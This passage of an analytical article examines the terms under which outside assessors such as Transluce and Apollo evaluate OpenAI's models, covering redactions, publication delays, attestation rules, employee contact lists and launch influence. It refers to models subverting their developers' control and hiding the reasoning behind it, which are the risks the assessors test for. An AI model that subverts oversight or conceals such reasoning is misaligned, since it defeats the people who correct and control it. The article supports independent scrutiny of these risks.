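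Transluce's published terms are looser. They let OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce keeps editorial control and can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

A more serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, however bad those results are. If Transluce had found a warning sign in the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, it could not have told the public. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's executives can't keep the findings from the committee.

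OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Security researchers usually allow this because a published jailbreak helps attackers until the company has fixed it. But the delay can continue after the model launches. If an assessor finds a flaw on 1 March and agrees to wait 90 days, and OpenAI launches the model on 1 April, customers will use it for about two months before they can read about the flaw.

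When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if necessary, raise the matter with the committee directly. This process is a safeguard because it doesn't leave the final decision to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing.

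### Attestation

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has some advantages. An employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, so an assessor should check before publishing. A formal statement also commits the company to a version of events, which makes a later denial more embarrassing.

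The rule works badly for information about people's motives and decisions. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a test because it would have delayed a launch. Apollo could publish that nobody ran the test, since test records could prove it. But if the manager gave the instruction in a meeting without notes, only OpenAI could confirm the reason, and it would have a strong reason not to. The evidence of a biased launch decision is often an account from someone who was there. Much of what the public knows about the night before the Challenger launch, for example, comes from the testimony of people who were on the call.

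Readers could treat an unexplained refusal to attest as a sign of a problem, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors, but readers would need to know roughly what the refusal was about.

### Talking to assessors

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI also approves a list of employees who can talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

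Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. She thinks this matters because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. She also said that none of the organisations had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

An assessor reading Slack before the Hugging Face attack might have noticed that the managers handling the July incident didn't know about the message board another team had seen in May. Under the rule Apollo accepted, a worried member of that team who was not on the list could not have told an assessor without OpenAI finding out.

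In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees another reason to be careful when it dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers denied it. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. He works with AI whistleblowers, so he is used to seeing such disputes from the employee's side.

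A company can reasonably dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but these dismissals are likely to make other employees more cautious, whether or not the accusations were true. An employee who tells METR about an ignored warning gains nothing personally and could lose a well-paid job. If the boundary between useful context and confidential information is unclear, the employee's safest choice is to say very little. The assessor may not notice, because an employee who is holding something back can look the same as one who has nothing to report.

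The approved list could help here, because the people on it know they may talk. To get this benefit, OpenAI would need to promise them in writing that it won't punish them for what they tell an assessor in good faith, and let assessors choose many of the names. The list discourages employees who are not on it from talking.

Shortly after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter. They asked for candid one-to-one conversations with staff and for protection against retaliation, but only for the evaluators. An evaluator who loses access can work on another company's models, whereas an employee who speaks up may lose their income and struggle to find another job in a small field.

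### Employee-level access

The letter's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive. They wanted embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, with exceptions for customers' data. They also wanted a time limit on redactions. Two months later, Transluce accepted much less from OpenAI and acknowledged that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

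Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its promises under the separate White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's claim plausible, but worries that the company is retreating from the stronger pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

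OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims being assessed.

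Starting small is reasonable because full access would let an outsider read trade secrets, customers' data and details of security weaknesses, and one careless assessor could do a lot of damage. But this argument is weaker because Anthropic gave six METR employees much broader access a month earlier and still protected its secrets through redactions. OpenAI's caution would also be more convincing if Altman had promised a limited pilot in September.

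The dispute escalated in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

The announced terms leave room for disagreement. OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models, checkpoints and data for the first of two stages, but the whole pilot was supposed to examine four claims: that training does not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can't learn much about internal use from one part of one model's training.

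Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a method in which a company makes specific claims about safety, and evaluators try to verify or refute them and publish the result. A single counterexample can refute the claim that training does not reward subversion, but verifying it requires looking at most of the training. Suppose training has eight parts and one of them rewards subversion. An evaluator who sees one part chosen at random has a seven in eight chance of missing the problem, and that chance could be higher if the company chooses the part. Finding no problem in that part would be weak evidence about the rest of the training, but OpenAI could still cite it as outside support for a launch.

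Apollo has the right to explain its conditions and limitations publicly, and has used that right. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, a complaint like Meinke's might have breached confidentiality.

### Whether an assessor can delay a launch

None of the four organisations has said publicly that it can delay a launch. They can warn OpenAI's managers and publish their findings, but redactions may weaken the published warning, and it may be delayed.

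Of OpenAI's outside assessors, Transluce comes closest to being able to stop a release, because its full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt one. But its six-week assessment runs until about mid-January 2027, and its terms don't require OpenAI to wait for the report before launching another model. The committee's part-time members would also have to read the findings, understand them and decide to act.

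Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. OpenAI could give them more weight without granting assessors a veto. For example, it could agree that when an assessor reports a serious problem before a launch, the model stays unreleased until the committee has considered the warning and replied in writing. Assessors could then delay a sound launch but not block it indefinitely.
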